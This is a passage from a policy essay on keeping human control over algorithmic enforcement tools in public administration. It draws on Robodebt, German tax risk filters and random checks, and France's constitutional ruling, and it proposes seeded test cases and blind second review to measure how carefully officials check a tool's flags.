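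Those who trust existing law are right that it places legal responsibility mainly on the public body, not on the official who clicked "confirm". Judicial review is directed at that body, and the GDPR also places its main duties on the organisation. But neither prevents an employer from disciplining the official, and a court that annuls one decision does not give the next official more time.

Robodebt partly supports both sides. Court cases under ordinary law forced the government to stop, but only after it had raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people. Later findings of serious corrupt conduct concerned two senior managers, which suggests that blame does not always fall on the most junior person. However, the scheme had removed officials from most of its decisions, so the managers often had no reviewer to blame.

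## Proposals for keeping control, and how to test them

Appeals and court cases usually come after someone has received a letter or lost a benefit. Four proposals would take effect earlier. One would restrict what a tool may learn, another would automate clear cases openly, a third would require evidence that human review works before a tool can be adopted, and the fourth would improve the review itself. All four depend on information that authorities seldom collect, especially how often officials catch wrong flags. An authority can estimate this cheaply by adding cases with known answers to the review queue.

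### Restricting what a tool may learn

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that lets authorities base decisions about individuals solely on an algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). The law's opponents argued that a self-learning algorithm could change the rules it applied, so the administration would not know which rules had produced a decision. The Council upheld the law but ruled that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, because the authority must be able to explain to people, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case.

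Under this proposal, an authority can still retrain a model on last year's verdicts, provided it examines and approves the new version, which then stays frozen until the next approval. Someone therefore has to take responsibility for each change in what the authority pursues.

The main weakness is the word "solely", because an authority could try to escape the limit, as with Article 22, by having an official click "confirm" on every flag. But retraining a tool on those clicks is dangerous because they are unreliable labels. Lawmakers could extend the approval rule to any tool that learns from officials' verdicts, as the AI Act will partly do for high-risk systems.

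Others want enforcement tools to learn more. In *Ensuring Compliance in the Digital Age*, published on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, Felix Pflücke argues that EU consumer law should copy financial regulation, where authorities monitor compliance in real time. He would feed enforcement results into shared data, so that regulators could find breaches sooner and legislators could see where the law fails. He also wants audits and a continuing role for human judgement. His plan is compatible with version approval if people examine the shared data before anyone trains a model on them.

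How useful approval is depends on what the approver looks at. Suppose an authority runs the old and new versions of its tool on the same 10,000 clauses. The new version flags 60 clauses that the old one did not, and drops 40 that the old one flagged. At twenty minutes each, an official can read all 100 in about 33 hours and see how enforcement would change. An approver who is told only that officials agree with the new version 92% of the time learns much less. If the tool also searches a database of stored examples, the approver has to check additions to the database too.

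### Automating clear cases openly

If officials confirm nearly every flag of a certain type without reading it, an authority could admit that software decides those cases, tell the people affected and give them a good way to appeal. It would then stop collecting confirmations that involve no judgement, so it could not mistake them for human review or use them as training labels. Its officials could spend their time on harder cases.

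Two American law professors have made the broader argument for automation. Cary Coglianese, writing with Alicia Lai in 2022, argued that critics should compare software with how officials actually decide, which can also be biased and hard to inspect. Aziz Huq argued in 2020 against a general right to a human decision and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

Germany applies this approach to income tax on a very large scale. The law that introduced fully automated procedures took effect on 1 January 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices issue an assessment automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

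*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2020), a report by the audit office of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, describes a risk filter that checks each income tax return. If the filter finds no risk, the assessment can go out without any official reading the return. If it finds one, such as a figure far from last year's, it flags what an official should check. The return must also have a field where taxpayers can explain why an official should look at their case, and filling it in takes the return out of fully automated processing.

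The law was meant to compensate for a growing shortage of staff, according to *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, 2025), an answer from Berlin's finance department to a member of the city's parliament. People filed more than 52 million tax returns electronically in 2024, according to a paper published by the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg). Officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return (Kube 2021, in *Steuer 4.0*).

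Two German judges' associations accepted that tax offices needed automation, but insisted that it should only assist and that taxation must remain equal and lawful (Deutscher Richterbund, *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme des Deutschen Richterbundes und des Bundes Deutscher Finanzrichterinnen und Finanzrichter*, 2015).

Telling people that a decision was automated is a weak point. Under the French law, each automated decision must include a statement that an algorithm produced it, and people can ask for the algorithm's main features. In Baden-Württemberg, taxpayers learn about automated processing from general information on tax office websites, according to a government answer published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg.

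Appeals seem to be a stronger check on errors that hurt taxpayers, but they don't reveal errors in taxpayers' favour, because people who are taxed too little have no reason to object. Lawyers writing for Chambers report that historically more than 70% of objections to German tax assessments have ended in the taxpayer's favour, though this figure covers all assessments, including those handled by an official. When auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate examined 488 assessments, they found tax set more than €184,000 too low and almost €9,000 too high, so about 95% of the wrongly assessed money favoured taxpayers.

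The German system shares one feature with Robodebt. A tax office should not consult the taxpayer before replacing a figure in the return with one that an employer had to report, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026). This is less dangerous than in Robodebt because the German office uses an annual wage to calculate an annual tax, while Robodebt used annual wages to guess what people had earned each fortnight.

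The argument for open automation holds for cases that really are clear. The experience of El Salvador's consumer authority supports it. The authority first planned to have AI draft its penalty decisions, but found this impractical for simple, repetitive work. Instead, it built templates that legal staff complete and check, for breaches that do not depend on a trader's intent and usually come with indisputable evidence. UNCTAD reports that procedures that took six to eight months now take about two, and gives the staff some of the credit. The gym's clause is not clear in this sense, so it would be a poor candidate for this approach.

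### Random checks in German tax offices

When the German filter wrongly passes a return, no official sees the mistake. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code therefore requires officials to comprehensively check a sufficient number of randomly selected returns. Officials must also review the returns the filter flags and be able to select others themselves, and the authorities must regularly check whether the system works. The Code keeps the filter's details secret where publishing them could endanger equal and lawful taxation. French law limits secrecy more strictly, barring an authority from letting an algorithm decide alone if the authority can't disclose how it works without revealing a protected secret.

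In Rhineland-Palatinate, a legal duty to make random checks weakened in practice. The state's auditors examined 488 assessments that had been randomly selected for officials to check, and found that officials had checked them no more thoroughly than other cases. The auditors found faults in 60%, but these included facts that officials had failed to clarify, so the share of wrong assessments may be lower. Officials had made further enquiries in only one case in five. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they had skipped simple checks such as the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace.

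These faults also affect the filter. Working groups of federal and state officials use the results of random checks to adjust its rules and look for risks it misses. If an official approves a randomly chosen return without reading it properly, the groups receive false evidence that the filter correctly classified it as free of risk. The auditors also found that almost 40% of the cases they examined contained wrongly recorded data.

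The state's tax administration replied that most of these cases predated new training, and that officials had since begun correcting more returns. The auditors wanted managers to sign off the random cases as well, but the administration said this did not fit a national plan for sign-off rules that was then in preparation.

Bavaria's auditors had a similar dispute with the finance ministry. According to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023), the ministry decided against special quality teams because there was no evidence across the states that they helped. The auditors pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so evidence from several states could hardly exist. A committee of the Bavarian parliament told the government to report again by November 2024.

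North Rhine-Westphalia has since given software a larger role in choosing which returns to pass. In May 2025, it began testing an AI tool in tax offices in Brühl, Bielefeld, Hamm and Lübbecke, starting with ordinary employees' returns (PwC, *Nordrhein-Westfalen setzt als erstes Bundesland auf Künstliche Intelligenz in der Steuerveranlagung*, 2025). The tool looks for patterns that suggest a return needs no check and can go through automatically. Four more offices joined in October (IWW, *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus*). The tool's most serious mistakes will be returns it wrongly passes, so careful random checks matter even more for this tool.

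Such checks need few staff. Rhineland-Palatinate makes over 1.3 million income tax assessments a year and cut the share it selects at random from 3% to 2%, the level in other states. That leaves about 26,000 cases a year. Checking them for 20 minutes each would take roughly 8,700 hours, a year's work for about five people. At an hour each, it would take about fifteen people.

### Evidence before adoption

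Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight. None required authorities to test how well people worked with a tool before adopting it. Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier to adopt a bad tool and to blame the reviewer later.

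He uses a Wisconsin court case to show the contradiction. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score that can't change any sentence is useless, and if the score can change sentences, the court should want evidence that it improves them.

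Green's alternative has two stages. An authority would first have to publish a written case for the tool. It could not use a tool that violates fundamental rights, however accurate it was. For other tools, the case would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is:

- With little need for discretion and a trustworthy tool, software can make most or all of the decisions.
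- With a great need for discretion and an untrustworthy tool, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the authority should add the tool only if research shows that it helps.

Under this scheme, UOKiK could largely automate checking whether a firm's late bills exceed PLN 2 million. But it would need evidence before using even a good tool to help officials assess the gym's clause. Green and the defenders of open automation therefore agree about many simple cases.

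Green would gather the evidence by testing the tool first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the authority's case. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The main objection is that officials who review carefully in a two-hour experiment may become careless two years later. Green proposes also monitoring them after adoption, and cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms has changed over time. But this makes the approval less important than the monitoring. An approval that expired after two years unless the authority produced new test results would deal with such changes better than a permanent one.

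Elected bodies can also approve bad schemes, as Australia's cabinet did with Robodebt after receiving misleading papers. Green's requirement that the authority publish its case would help, since lawyers outside the government could then have challenged the claim that Robodebt needed no new legislation. If an authority rejects a tool, its officials may also go on deciding unfairly without one, so a fair test would compare officials who use the tool with officials who don't.

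### Better review

Other reforms would change how officials work. Officials could record a first opinion before seeing the flag, explain why they accept flags as well as why they reject them, and have protected time for each case. The authority could also limit which verdicts it uses to train the tool.

Asking for an opinion first has some experimental support. Green cites studies in which people made better use of a tool's advice after committing to a preliminary answer. For the gym's contract, the official would read the whole document and note any problems before the software highlighted a clause. That would make the official more likely to notice the paragraph that lets members leave for free, and perhaps an unfair term that the tool missed.

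The Home Office built an incentive to accept recommendations into IPIC. Asking officials for reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation would remove that incentive, but they might copy the tool's explanation. A better form could ask for something that the flag does not contain, such as the number of another paragraph that affects the clause. Green includes written justifications for overrides among the measures that still need evaluation.

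Protected time depends partly on staffing. UNCTAD reports that the Korea Consumer Agency, which uses AI to search case law and draft reports, found it difficult to involve subject experts in early tests because of workload. An agency that can't spare experts to test a new tool will probably struggle to give them time to check it every day.

Limiting which labels a tool is trained on would help even where review is imperfect. UOKiK's "special keys" already limit who can confirm a flag. An authority could go further and train its tool only on court rulings and on verdicts that officials reached without seeing the flag, though it would then have fewer labels.

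Green doubts that better review can solve the problem. Authorities often adopt a tool because it predicts better than people do, then ask those same people to catch its errors. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Careful review can also make an unjust tool seem legitimate.

This objection is weaker for contract screening than for predicting crime. UOKiK adopted ARBUZ mainly to handle more contracts, and an official can read together the paragraphs that the tool scored separately. Current language models can also read a whole contract, so officials are losing part of that advantage, but officials can still ask the gym for information that the contract doesn't contain.

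A more practical objection is that the authority saves little time if officials form a full opinion on every case first. Tax officials in Rhineland-Palatinate worked in a similar way, assigning each case to a risk class after looking at all of it. The audit report *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2021) concludes that this contradicted the purpose of the system, which was to limit human checks to specific points. An authority can avoid most of the extra work by asking for a first opinion only on a random sample, but it then needs another way to find out how carefully officials handle the rest.

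### A test with 50 seeded terms

Suppose a small panel reads full contracts and chooses 50 terms it finds lawful to use as seeded flags. It gives each one a realistic score and reason, and adds them to the queue over three months. Officials know the authority runs such tests, but not which flags are seeded. The panel stops any letters about the seeded terms before they go out.

Officials reject 10 of the 50. The share of lawful terms that they catch, *r*, is therefore about 10/50, or 0.2. In the same three months they override 8% of the real flags. If they catch only a fifth of the false alarms, that 8% must be a fifth of the total. False alarms then make up 0.08/0.2, or 40%, of the real flags, and the tool's precision is

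1 − 0.08/0.2 = 0.6.

Officials agree with the tool 92% of the time, but only 60% of its flags are right.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Officials can't recognise the seeded terms. If they can, they will check those more carefully, and both *r* and the precision will come out too high.
- The seeded terms are as hard to judge as real false alarms. If officials catch 20% of the seeded terms but only 16% of the real false alarms, the precision is 1 − 0.08/0.16, or 50%.
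- Officials never reject a term that really is unfair. If they wrongly reject 2% of those, the precision is about 67%. The panel could measure this by seeding some unfair terms too.
- The panel's own answers are correct.

Chance adds more uncertainty, because officials might reject 6 or 15 of another 50 seeded terms without having changed how they work. The table gives 95% ranges, calculated so that they contain the true value of *r* in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The calculation treats the 8% override rate as exact, so the real uncertainty about precision is somewhat larger.

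| Seeded terms | Rejected | Range for *r* | Range for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 29% to 76% |
| 200 | 40 | 0.15 to 0.26 | 47% to 69% |
| 500 | 100 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 52% to 66% |

With 50 seeded terms, the authority can't tell whether most of its flags are right. But it learns that its officials are not checking properly, because even at the top of the range for *r* they miss two thirds of the false alarms. If they had rejected 48 of the 50, the range would have been 0.86 to 0.99, and the authority could have been fairly confident in their work.

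The test can also distinguish between the two officials in the earlier example who both had an override rate of 10%. The hurried one caught 50 of 350 false alarms, so at that rate would reject about 7 of the 50 seeded terms, while the careful one would reject all 50.

An authority should be cautious about using the results to discipline individuals. Officials who fear punishment for missing a seeded term may start rejecting doubtful flags to be safe, which would leave unfair terms in contracts.

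### Blind second review and other measurements

An authority can test the tool itself with blind second review, in which a second official judges a random sample of the flagged clauses without seeing the score, the tool's reason or the first official's verdict. If the second official finds 30 of 50 flagged clauses unfair, the 95% range for the tool's precision is 46% to 72%. That is narrower than the range from 50 seeded terms and takes about the same 17 hours of reading. However, this method assumes that the second official is right. Two careful officials may disagree about the gym's clause, so the authority should also measure how often its staff disagree without the tool.

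The sample should include some clauses that the tool did not flag. Otherwise the second official knows that the tool flagged every clause in the sample. Several hundred unflagged clauses would also give some idea of what the tool misses.

Review times can reveal the least careful reviews. An official who confirms a flag 20 seconds after opening it has not read the contract. A long review time is much weaker evidence of care, since the official may have left the file open while doing something else.

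Authorities could also publish their override rates, which would let courts and researchers notice sudden changes. Some official guidance warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as solely automated. Green replies that people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. The override rate makes a bad target because an office told to override at least 10% of flags could do so by rejecting correct ones. Authorities should therefore publish the rate together with the results of seeded tests and blind reviews.

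A consumer authority could run all these tests for little money. A year's testing might consist of 200 seeded terms, 200 blind reviews of flagged clauses and 500 random checks of unflagged ones. At twenty minutes each, the 900 clauses would take 300 hours, less than a fifth of one employee's working year. Preparing the seeded terms would take extra time, and someone outside the team that runs the tool should mark the results.

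### Current practice and the UNCTAD checklist

Some authorities were using parts of these methods in 2025 and 2026, such as the German random checks, Queensland's weekly audits of its camera software and DWP's random mix of high- and low-scoring claims. A seeded test would show how often officials catch a false alarm, which none of these measures does.

UNCTAD's checklist is the closest thing consumer authorities have to shared guidance on such tools. Its 15 items range from choosing a suitable problem to saving energy, and several concern control. Under these, authorities should decide which tasks need a human, train officials to question a tool's output, have a qualified legal officer approve enforcement recommendations, and document decisions well enough for an audit.

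The checklist does not mention override rates, seeded cases, blind review or checks of unflagged cases. It also does not include a step for authorities to approve a retrained version before using it. It suggests measuring accuracy, speed and user satisfaction in quarterly reviews, but does not explain how to measure accuracy independently of officials' verdicts. If officials stopped reading the contracts, speed and satisfaction could both improve, and so could the figures the checklist suggests publishing, such as the number of cases reviewed and the time saved.

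The accompanying case studies from five countries have the same gap. Thailand's consumer authority, for example, promises that qualified staff always review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, and it regularly audits its systems. But the case study does not report how often the staff disagree with the software.

The checklist also advises authorities to budget for training, upgrades and cybersecurity, but not for testing the officials' review. UNCTAD describes the checklist as a living document, so its members can still add such testing. The quarterly reviews would be a convenient time to examine the results from 50 seeded terms. UOKiK, which helped draft the checklist, could try the test on ARBUZ first.
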